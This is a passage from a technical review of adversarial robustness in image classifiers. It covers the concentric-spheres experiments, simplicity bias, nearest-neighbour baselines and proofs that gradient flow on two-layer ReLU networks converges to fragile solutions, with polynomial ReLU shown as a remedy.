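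On five attributes of the real CelebA photographs, the RBF SVM was again more robust than the network. On two of them it was almost as accurate, scoring 93.7% against the network's 94.0% for "bangs" and 85.7% against 86.0% for "heavy makeup". The RBF SVM's lower accuracy on the pairs of CIFAR-10 classes is compatible with a real trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But low accuracy alone does not produce robustness, since the linear SVM was both the least accurate and the most fragile of the three learners on those pairs.

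Richardson and Weiss suspect that gradient descent approaches a large-margin boundary too slowly. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) makes this idea more specific with an example in which the classifier is robust once training has fully converged, but before then the boundary is poorly placed in the directions that lead away from the data. Something similar may happen with the symmetric faces, which hardly vary in most such directions and so give training little information about them.

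### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a much simpler dataset to examine where a network goes wrong. They placed two classes on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre never makes a mistake. To search for errors, they moved points only along their own sphere, so the correct label could not change.

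A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet the search found misclassified points at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs, which suits the task. After a rotation of the coordinates, its score is

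α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

and a positive score means the outer sphere. The network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. A typical point has its length spread over all 500 coordinates, so its score depends almost entirely on the average of the coefficients. Many individual coefficients can be wrong without causing errors on random points. But if one of them is 1.5, an attacker can move a point of the inner sphere towards that axis, where the score approaches 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the network gives the wrong answer.

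This network learned a perfect solution from 50 million training points. When trained on one million, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range. So on this dataset, more data and a suitable architecture together removed the fragility.

In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network with all its coefficients correct and kept training. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Higher confidence on typical points can lower the average loss even if the network does worse on the rarest points. This is direct evidence that ordinary training can move a network away from a robust solution.

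Gilmer and colleagues emphasise the geometry. They prove that in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy on that sphere and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For an error rate of one in ten million in 500 dimensions, this comes to about 0.23. Three networks came close to the limit for their error rates, so on this dataset a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. The theorem explains why even very rare errors lie near almost every point, but not why training leaves any errors when a perfect rule exists.

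The geometry of MNIST allows a far greater improvement in robustness. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3.

Other learners can classify the spheres robustly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links every pair of points closer than a chosen threshold. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. A threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one group and leaves the outer points isolated. Moving a point slightly barely changes its distances to other points, so its links stay the same. Standard networks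 struggle to become robust on this dataset in high dimensions, even when trained for robustness.

### Simple features that crowd out robust rules

In the spheres dataset, only the distance from the centre is useful for classification. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on datasets with many features that each predict the label perfectly. In one of these datasets, each input has 50 coordinates. The first is between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Along each of the other 49 coordinates, the classes alternate across five separate intervals, or slabs, so separating them takes four thresholds.

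A robust classifier can take a vote among all 50 coordinates. If reversing one coordinate's vote takes a perturbation of length a, reversing 25 takes one of length 5a, because Euclidean length grows with the square root of the number of coordinates changed. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is just as accurate, but a perturbation of length a is enough to fool it.

The networks used only the first coordinate. When Shah and colleagues randomly shuffled the values of all the other coordinates between inputs, the networks still separated the classes perfectly, but shuffling only the first reduced their performance to chance. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and for several optimizers. Networks could also learn the slabs, reaching 100% accuracy with them once the first coordinate was removed.

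They found the same pattern in pictures that placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class combined the digit 0 with a car and the other the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, relied entirely on the digit, even though GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple coordinate, one three-slab coordinate, and random noise. In d dimensions, the weights on the simple coordinate grow to roughly √d times those on the slab coordinate, which barely move from their starting values. Later theoretical papers study data in separate Gaussian clusters, for which a robust two-layer network provably exists.

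This bias toward simple features can also lower accuracy. When Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate only 95% accurate, fully connected networks still relied on it and reached about 95% test accuracy, even though every slab coordinate predicted the label perfectly. With adversarial training, the networks became somewhat more robust by combining several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones.

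Here the feature account and the training account are both right, because the networks rely on a brittle feature when they could do as well without it. It is less certain that the same is true for photographs, since their robust features may be less predictive than their brittle ones.

### The nearest neighbour as a baseline

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new image the label of the closest training image. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves that if the classes are separated, this rule becomes fully robust on new images as the training set grows without limit.

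They tested it on all 45 pairs of classes in each of three datasets and compared it with a ResNet-18. The table gives average clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy on test images, with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other two. They tuned TRADES separately for each pair.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour | Ordinary training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% / 79.4% | 99.9% / 3.3% | 99.9% / 97.1% |
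| Fashion-MNIST | 97.4% / 72.7% | 98.8% / 5.6% | 97.0% / 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.1% / 58.8% | 86.0% / 32.5% | 92.7% / 73.4% |

On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour rule was almost as accurate as the ordinary network and far more robust, so an accurate classifier of these digits need not be fragile. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour rule is too inaccurate to support the same conclusion. The ordinary network is also a poor baseline there. It was less accurate than the network trained adversarially with TRADES, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so the ordinary network may not have trained well.

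The nearest-neighbour rule is more robust than adversarially trained networks to perturbations they were not trained against. At an l2 limit of 1.74, more than three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, it classified 53.0% of test images correctly, compared with 27.9% for TRADES. Hagai and Weiss also found it more robust at that limit than almost all of 69 published CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity attacks.

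Nearest neighbours and RBF SVMs both compare images by their Euclidean distance in pixel space, which is also the distance used to measure perturbations in an l2 attack. This helps explain why small perturbations have little effect on these classifiers. But pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, which probably explains much of their lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. They show that robust rules can be learned from the same images, but not how to make such rules as accurate as a good network on varied photographs.

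### Changing the data while keeping the learner

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, kept the training method fixed and changed the images. They first showed that a reversible transformation of the data leaves the lowest possible clean error unchanged but can greatly change the robust error. Suppose images are spread evenly over the cube of possible CIFAR-10 pixel values. An l-infinity attack of 8/255 succeeds on about 6% of images if the label depends on whether the first pixel value is above one half, but on at least 92% if it depends on whether the average pixel value is above one half. Someone who knew the transformation could convert one dataset into the other and classify both perfectly.

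They then altered real datasets while keeping the objects recognizable. They smoothed the edges of MNIST digits, which turns some black and white pixels grey, and saturated CIFAR-10 photographs, which pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1. In the table, clean accuracy is for models trained ordinarily, and robust accuracy is for adversarially trained models under PGD attacks of size 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

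| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongly smoothed | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, strongly saturated | 92.9% | 79.4% |

The data affect how robust a network becomes, even when clean accuracy barely changes. Part of the explanation is that saturation moves images farther apart while the attacker's limit stays the same. With fully saturated images, a classifier could undo any perturbation smaller than 0.5 by rounding each pixel value to 0 or 1. Adversarially trained networks seem to have learned something equivalent to this rounding, since their clean and robust accuracy on such images were nearly the same, at 80.0% and 79.7%.

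The distance between classes does not fully explain the differences in robustness. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the black and white digits until the average l2 distance between classes matched that of moderately smoothed digits. An adversarially trained network kept its answer under attack on 98.5% of the low-contrast digits and on 89.6% of the smoothed ones. Letting the attack move pixels outside the allowed range hardly changed the results on CIFAR-10, so it also matters little that a saturated pixel can move in only one direction within that range.

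Ding and colleagues measured robustness only after adversarial training, so their results do not show whether ordinary networks would become robust on saturated images. They also did not know the best possible robust accuracy for any version of the dataset, and it may differ between versions. Their experiment therefore shows that the data affect robustness, but not whether they change the best possible robust accuracy or how close training comes to it. These two effects can be separated for the generated faces because the Bayes-optimal classifier is known, and there the shortfall comes from training.

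## Why gradient flow converges to fragile two-layer networks

On the symmetric face images, convolutional networks did not learn a robust rule that another learner came close to finding, but the experiments could not show which part of the training was responsible. For networks with one hidden layer, theorists have proved which solutions gradient flow approaches. They have also proved that on some data all of these solutions are fragile, even though a robust network of the same kind exists.

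### What gradient flow maximises

The networks in these proofs compute the score

N(x) = Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons and the sign of the score gives the class. Neuron j has input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. The function σ, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron is switched off when its input is below zero. If all the weights and biases are multiplied by c, the score is multiplied by c². A network with this property, for any fixed power of c, is called homogeneous. Rescaling the weights never changes the sign of the score, so the network's answers and its robustness depend only on the direction of θ, the long vector that lists all its weights and biases.

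The usual loss functions keep falling as an example's score on the correct side rises. With the exponential loss, an example with a score of q on the correct side adds e^(−q) to the total, which never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. As they grow, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the loss. If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the first contributes about 150 times as much to the loss as the second. Doubling all the weights quadruples the scores to 20 and 40, and the first then contributes almost 500 million times as much. Late in training, the network therefore improves mainly by raising its lowest score relative to the size of its weights.

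Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, made this precise. They proved that a smoothed version of this ratio never falls once the loss is low enough, and that the weights approach directions that satisfy the KKT conditions of the following problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This is the parameter-space margin problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The KKT conditions are the first-order conditions that an optimal solution must meet. Lyu and Li's proof did not establish whether the direction of the weights converges. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that it does in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*.

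The combined theorem makes no assumption about the data, the network's width or its starting weights. It requires only a homogeneous network, an exponential or logistic loss, and a point in training when the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) similarly analyzes two other optimizers.

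For a linear classifier, any KKT point is the best solution. For a network it may not be, but the conditions still say a lot about the weights. Each training example gets a multiplier λᵢ, which is zero unless its score is exactly 1 and is never negative. The weights of each hidden neuron are then

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if example i switches neuron j on and 0 if it leaves the neuron off. (Exactly at the threshold, it can be anything in between.) So every neuron ends up as a signed sum of the training examples that activate it. The fragility proofs rest largely on this formula.

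### Why small weights need not mean a robust network

For a linear classifier with weights w, the distance from an example to the boundary is its score divided by the length of w. The smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 therefore put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In a network, the distance depends on how quickly the score changes as the input moves, which the total size of the weights only roughly indicates. Lyu and Li's ratio gives a lower bound on the distance. They hoped that longer training would make networks more robust by raising this bound, but the distance can still be far from the best possible.

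*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which smaller weights make a network less robust. The example has d training points at right angles to one another, each of length √d, with half labelled positive. It compares two networks, each with one hidden neuron per training point and output weights of 1 or −1.

In the first network, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Its input is 2 − 1 = 1 at its own training point and −1 at every other, well below its threshold. In the second network, neuron j has weights xⱼ/d and no bias, so its input is 1 at its own point and 0 at every other. Both networks classify every training point correctly with an output margin of exactly 1, and the second has smaller weights.

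In the second network, though, each training point leaves all the other neurons exactly at their thresholds, so a small push can switch on many of them at once. Moving a positive point slightly towards all d/2 negative points changes its score from 1 to −1, and the perturbation has length 2.8 however large d is. The first network withstands perturbations of length up to √d/2, which is 50 when d is 10,000.

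### Nearly perpendicular training points

Vardi and colleagues then prove that gradient flow leads to fragile networks on a class of datasets. The m training points again have length √d, but they only need to be nearly perpendicular. If p is the largest absolute inner product between any two points, m can be at most about d/(3(p + 1)). Randomly drawn points usually satisfy this when m is at most about √d/log d.

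On such data, a network with one neuron per training point withstands perturbations of order √d. No network can do better than that order, because the points themselves are only about that far apart. But if each class has a fixed share of the points, then at every KKT point of the margin problem the vector

z = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ,

with a suitable positive η, has a length of order only √(d/m) and fools the network on every training example. The attacker subtracts z from the positive examples and adds it to the negative ones.

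The proof considers a positive example from which the attacker subtracts z. By the formula for wⱼ, the weight vector of a neuron with a positive output weight is a sum of positive examples minus a sum of negative ones. It therefore has a positive inner product with z, so subtracting z lowers the neuron's input. For neurons with negative output weights, the signs in the sum are reversed, so their inputs rise and they push the score down.

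Some of these negative neurons may start out switched off, and raising their input then has no effect at first. Vardi and colleagues show that the KKT conditions limit how far below the threshold they can be. The first part of the perturbation brings them all up to the threshold, and the rest lowers the score from 1 to −1 or less. The negative neurons must be strong enough to do this because they also have to give every negative training example a score of −1.

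The theorem covers every KKT point of the margin problem, including the best solution. An algorithm that solved the problem perfectly would therefore also produce a fragile network, so gradient flow getting stuck at a poor solution does not explain the fragility.

The theorem covers only attacks on the training examples, and only when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. The limit on the number of examples seemed to matter little in experiments. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to about 32,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels. At least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the lowest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all of these. Varying the number of hidden neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in ordinary training,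 and raised the learning rate along the way.

### Clusters and new examples

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both limits in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. All points in a cluster belong to the same class, and random noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 shifts every coordinate. The training set needs about k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster, and can contain many more than d examples.

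The robust network again has one neuron per cluster. The neuron for cluster j, whose centre is μⱼ, has weights 4μⱼ/d and a bias of −2, so its input is about 4 − 2 = 2 on examples from that cluster and about −2 on examples from the others. This network classifies almost every new example correctly and withstands perturbations of up to √d/8.

Frei and colleagues prove that the KKT points also classify almost every new example correctly, however many neurons the network has, so harmful overfitting does not explain the fragility. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation in the direction Σ yⱼμⱼ, of length on the order of √(d/k), flips the classification of almost every new example.

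The factor of √k also appears in a simple linear classifier that adds up the cluster centres. If its weights are Σ yⱼμⱼ/d, it gives each centre a score of about 1. Each centre contributes a vector of length 1/√d to the weights, and the sum of k such perpendicular vectors has length √(k/d). The distance from a centre to the decision boundary is the score divided by this length, which is about √(d/k). The robust network responds to only one centre near any example, so its score changes much more slowly as the input moves. The networks at the KKT points are not linear, but Frei and colleagues show that they also respond to all k centres at once.

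When σ = 1/√d, the nearest-neighbour rule also classifies almost every new example correctly, but fooling it takes a perturbation of order √d. So two learners with nearly perfect accuracy on the same data differ greatly in robustness, as the training account predicts. Because this difference is proved, it cannot be an artefact of a weak attack.

The theorem mainly concerns very high dimensions and many clusters. The gap between the robust network and the trained one grows only as √k, so with ten clusters it is a factor of about three, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. The conditions on the clusters are also strict. If the inputs have as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, the cluster centres are perpendicular and σ = 1/√d, the conditions allow at most nine clusters.

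### An example with 100 clusters

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) uses a version of this setting in which the distances are easy to calculate. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular cluster centres of length 1, the first 50 positive and the other 50 negative, with no noise. Let u₁, …, u₁₀₀ be the components of an input along these centres. At the first centre, u₁ is 1 and the other components are 0.

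The averaged classifier has only two hidden neurons, one for each class:

F(x) = σ(u₁ + … + u₅₀) − σ(u₅₁ + … + u₁₀₀).

Its score at the first centre is 1. Suppose an attacker lowers each of the first 50 components by t and raises each of the other 50 by t. The score becomes

(1 − 50t) − 50t = 1 − 100t,

which reaches zero at t = 0.01. The length of this perturbation is √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1, and anything longer in the same direction flips the answer. With K clusters, the distance is 1/√K.

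A network with one neuron per cluster can use a bias to ignore small components:

G(x) = σ(u₁ − ¼) + … + σ(u₅₀ − ¼) − σ(u₅₁ − ¼) − … − σ(u₁₀₀ − ¼).

Its score at the first centre is ¾. Suppose the attacker lowers u₁ by a and raises m of the negative components by c each. The score becomes

(¾ − a) − m(c − ¼),

which is zero when a + mc = (m + 3)/4. The shortest perturbation that satisfies this has a = c, and its length is

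(m + 3) / (4√(m + 1)).

This is 0.71 for m = 1, 0.72 for m = 2 and 1.86 for m = 50. Switching off the first neuron without raising any other component takes a perturbation of length 0.75. The shortest attack therefore moves the input halfway towards a single negative centre, and G's classification does not change under any perturbation shorter than 1/√2, or about 0.71. No classifier can do better at every centre, since centres of opposite classes are only √2 apart. Min and Vidal obtain the same limit for a network without biases that uses a different activation function.

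One neuron per cluster is not enough without the biases. If both biases of magnitude 1/4 are set to zero, the attacker can use all 50 negative components at once, and the distance falls to 1/√51, or about 0.14.

The table compares the three networks, each scaled to give a score of 1 at the positive centres and −1 at the negative ones. The squared weight length is the quantity minimised in the margin problem, without the factor of ½, calculated for the division of the weights between the two layers that makes it smallest.

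| Network | Hidden neurons | Squared weight length | Distance at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 2 | 28 | 0.10 |
| One neuron per cluster, no biases | 100 | 200 | 0.14 |
| One neuron per cluster, with biases | 100 | 275 | 0.71 |

The averaged network needs about a tenth of the squared weight norm of the robust one, because each of its neurons covers 50 clusters. Of these three networks, the best solution to the margin problem is the least robust.

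Training does seem to find the averaged network. Min and Vidal trained a network with 2,000 hidden neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, six of them positive, starting from very small weights. The neurons that contributed most to the score all pointed towards the average of one class or the other. Early in training, the score is close to zero everywhere, so all the examples influence the weights about equally. A neuron that responds to several positive clusters therefore turns towards their average before it grows.

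Min and Vidal conjectured the final outcome, and Li and colleagues proved a version of it in their work on feature averaging. They show that ordinary gradient descent reaches such averages in a finite number of steps if it starts from small weights and the output weights stay fixed. The finite number of steps matters because the KKT theorem describes only the limit of endless training, which the weights approach slowly. However, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the decision boundary may settle quickly even when the weights grow slowly.

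### Fragility left over from the starting weights

In the limit described by the KKT theorem, every neuron is a sum of training examples, so it is insensitive to any direction in which the data do not vary. After finite training, a network can still be sensitive to such directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training examples. Because the examples have no component perpendicular to the subspace, the perpendicular part of the weights keeps its random starting value throughout training.

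An attacker can exploit these leftover weights. Melamed and colleagues take the part of each neuron's weights that is perpendicular to the data subspace, add up these parts for neurons with negative output weights, and subtract those for neurons with positive ones. Moving an input in the resulting direction lowers its score, and moving it the opposite way raises it. The same direction works for every point in the subspace. The step needed to change the network's answer is at most proportional to the point's score, provided that the data leave a fixed share of the dimensions unused and a fixed share of the neurons that oppose the current answer are switched on. For the training examples with the lowest scores, this step is much shorter than the input.

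The proof needs far more unused dimensions than hidden neurons (tens of thousands for a network with 100 neurons), but Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their technique. The assumption that the data leaves these dimensions unused is only roughly true of photographs. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, so the training data still contains a little information about the rest.

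Longer training should reduce this kind of fragility, but very slowly. The scores grow roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so doubling the perturbation size that the proof guarantees is enough to change the prediction requires squaring the training time. Using smaller starting weights works faster, as does penalizing large weights, which shrinks the leftover part at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, with MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The network became more robust to perturbations perpendicular to the data's subspace and to unrestricted ones, but hardly more robust to perturbations within the subspace.

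The perturbation that Frei and colleagues found is a sum of cluster centres, so it lies within that subspace. Smaller starting weights should therefore do little against it, and Li and colleagues in fact assume small starting weights when they prove that the averages form. The two results describe separate ways training can leave a network fragile.

### A predictive direction that the network could have ignored

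The direction that fools the averaged network also predicts the label. In the example with 100 clusters, the feature

f(x) = (u₁ + … + u₅₀) − (u₅₁ + … + u₁₀₀)

is 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one. By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, no feature can be more useful, yet a perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 reverses it. Frei and colleagues prove that the corresponding feature in their noisy clusters gives the right label for almost every new example. These data therefore contain a useful, non-robust feature, and the trained networks rely on it, just as the feature account says. But the network G is equally accurate on the 100 centres without relying on that feature, so the data do not force a network to be fragile.

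A similar calculation applies to the relabelling experiment, which provided the best evidence for the feature account. Suppose an attacker moves each of the 100 centres by 0.15 in the direction that fools F and gives it the opposite label. Let U be the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, a vector of length 10. When the altered points are added up, each multiplied by the sign of its new label, the original centres contribute −U because their labels are all flipped. Each perturbation contributes 0.015U, so the 100 perturbations contribute 1.5U and the total is 0.5U. A linear classifier with these weights classifies every unaltered centre correctly, even though the weights were computed only from mislabelled points.

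This calculation covers a simple summing rule, and a trained network might behave differently. Still, it shows that relabelled adversarial examples can teach a learner the correct classes even when a robust and equally accurate classifier exists.

### Why transfer does not implicate the data

The perturbation in Frei and colleagues' theorem depends only on the cluster centres and their classes. It therefore fools two-layer networks of any width that gradient flow reaches from any starting weights, even if they were trained on different samples of the data. This transfer, which researchers often take as a sign that the fragility comes from the data the networks have in common, also depends on their shared implicit bias. Without that bias, they would not all rely on the same direction. At the first centre, a perturbation of 0.15 flips the averaged network's classification but only lowers G's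 score from 0.75 to 0.735.

Adversarial perturbations can transfer between networks even when no feature predicts the label. Vardi and colleagues used random labels in their experiments, so nothing about a new point could predict its label. Their theorem allows any labels as long as neither class is too small, and the vector z depends only on the training set. All the networks that gradient flow can reach on that training set are therefore vulnerable to the same perturbation.

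Other work on two-layer networks links the transfer of adversarial attacks to similar training. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proved that linear classifiers and certain two-layer ReLU networks often share adversarial directions if they are trained on similar datasets. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), three wide networks trained on MNIST from different random seeds had almost the same loss gradients, so an attack that follows one network's gradient should also work on the others.

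The perturbation in Frei and colleagues' theorem would score high on the measure that Crawford and colleagues used to separate bugs from features, so it would count as a feature of the data. That would be correct, since the perturbation's direction is predictive, but the score could not show that a robust network existed.

The perturbations that Melamed and colleagues describe, by contrast, depend on each network's random starting weights. Perturbations in nearly unrelated directions would fool two networks with different starting weights, so these perturbations should rarely transfer, and they fit the definition of adversarial bugs. Transfer would be much stronger evidence that non-robustness originates in the data if the same adversarial example also fooled an equally accurate learner with a different implicit bias, such as the nearest-neighbour rule on well-separated clusters.

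## Changing the activation, the labels or the training time in two-layer networks

On data that fall into many separate clusters, gradient flow makes the neurons of a two-layer ReLU network respond to averages of clusters, and the resulting classifier is fragile. Later work kept the inputs the same and found that changing either the activation function or the labels was enough for training to find a robust classifier. Frei and colleagues proved that every solution gradient flow can approach in the original setting is fragile, so longer training cannot make the classifier robust. Longer training can help only when the solution it approaches is robust, and even then the improvement may be very slow.

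### An activation that penalizes large angles

Min and Vidal replaced ReLU with a polynomial ReLU. A hidden neuron with input weights w and output weight v then adds

v × σ(w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p − 1)

to the score. If p is 1, this is the ordinary ReLU network without biases. For an input of length 1, the neuron's contribution equals its ReLU contribution multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3, a neuron at 60 degrees to the input contributes a quarter of what it would with ReLU, while a neuron that points straight at the input loses nothing.

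The penalty changes which way neurons turn during training. If the starting weights are very small, neurons turn before they grow. While a neuron turns, each cluster of its own class that activates it pulls it with a strength proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.6 with cluster A and 0.3 with cluster B, so it leans towards A by two to one. With ReLU (p = 1), both clusters pull equally hard, and the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 2, the pulls are also two to one, so the lean doesn't change. With p = 3, the pulls are 0.36 and 0.09, or four to one, so the neuron leans further towards A until it points at A alone.

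If every neuron ends up on a single cluster, the network for the earlier example with 100 clusters computes

H(x) = σ(u₁)³ + … + σ(u₅₀)³ − σ(u₅₁)³ − … − σ(u₁₀₀)³.

Raising all 50 negative components by 0.1 takes a perturbation of length 0.71. This would add 5 to the negative side without the cubes, but it adds only 0.05 with them. Cubing therefore suppresses small components, as the biases do in the robust ReLU network. Like that network, H withstands any perturbation shorter than 1/√2, or about 0.71, however many clusters there are, while the averaged ReLU network fails at 0.1.

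### From conjecture to proof

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved this robustness only for classifiers they constructed by hand. They also proved that, early in training on data consisting of the exact cluster centres, a neuron close to the average of its class moves closer to it with ReLU but away from it when p is 3 or more. They conjectured that training with p between 3 and some upper limit ends near a network like H, and simulations with 10 and 20 clusters were consistent with this.

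Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the conjecture for every fixed p above 2. They also proved that perturbations of length 1/√2, which reach the point halfway between two cluster centres, can defeat any classifier on at least one whole class. If a classifier resists these perturbations on one positive cluster, it must label all the halfway points between that cluster and the negative clusters as positive, so an attacker can fool it on every negative cluster. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the most accurate rule for these data and in effect picks the nearest cluster centre, comes close to this limit, so it is about as robust as a classifier can be.

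The proof has strict conditions. It uses the squared loss instead of the usual classification losses, and it assumes narrow clusters and extremely small starting weights. For ten clusters whose points lie about 0.1 from centres of length 1, the required starting scale is around 10⁻⁸⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each neuron must also start clearly closer to one centre than to the others, which almost never happens with random weights in high dimensions. But in a simulation with a starting scale of 10⁻⁷ and random directions, gradient descent reached the same solution, only more slowly. This suggests that the conditions are needed more for the method of proof than for training.

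Other simulations by Min and Vidal used 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all became fragile. The polynomial ReLU network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier. Then they removed the division by ‖w‖^(p − 1). The network could still represent the same functions, because its output weights can absorb the missing factor, but training produced a fragile one. The original polynomial ReLU network also became fragile when its starting weights were much larger. All these networks classified the training data perfectly.

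This is strong evidence for the training account on these data, because changing how the weights were parameterized changed whether the result was robust, while the examples and the set of available functions stayed the same. The parameter-space margin problem suggests why. For the 100-cluster example, the table gives the smallest squared length of weights that give a score of 1 on the correct side at every centre.

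| Activation | Two averaged neurons | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28 | 200 |
| Polynomial ReLU, p = 3 | 1,414 | 200 |
| Cubed ReLU without the division | 66 | 175 |

An averaged neuron is at a large angle to each of its clusters, so the angle penalty means it needs a larger weight norm to reach the same margin. For any number of clusters split evenly between the classes, the solution with the smaller norm changes at p = 2, the same value at which the neurons stop turning towards the average. Without the division, large input weights raise the score so efficiently that averaging again needs the smaller norm. This comparison covers only two candidate solutions, and the effect of larger starting weights shows that the outcome does not depend on the margin problem alone.

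The optimizer can also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) shows theoretically that, on another dataset of Gaussian clusters, a two-layer ReLU network learns a linear rule when trained with gradient descent, but a nonlinear rule closer to the Bayes-optimal one when trained with the Adam optimizer.

### Polynomial ReLU on real images

Min and Vidal also trained two-layer networks on MNIST digits, with ordinary starting weights and no adversarial examples. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

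| Test | ReLU | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| l-infinity limit 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| l-infinity limit 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| l2 limit 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| l2 limit 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

The gain comes with almost no loss of clean accuracy, so there are more robust solutions, about as accurate, that ordinary ReLU training on these digits does not find. The result is still far below that of adversarial training, with which Ding and colleagues reached 95.1% on MNIST at an l-infinity limit of 0.3. Min and Vidal's l-infinity attack relied on gradients, which high powers can make very small, so a gradient-free attack might find more errors.

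The theory does not explain this gain, because each digit has its own label and no class is made up of several labelled clusters. Min and Vidal also tried a task closer to the theory, in which the network classified digits as even or odd. Robustness again rose with p, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. The hidden layer's activations varied in more directions than with ReLU, and Min and Vidal suspect that this is why the network was more robust.

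Features from a pretrained network fit the cluster model more closely than raw pixels do. Min and Vidal used a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet to extract features from the photographs in Caltech256, and grouped the dataset's 256 object classes arbitrarily into ten. A polynomial ReLU network trained on these features became more accurate and more robust as p increased.

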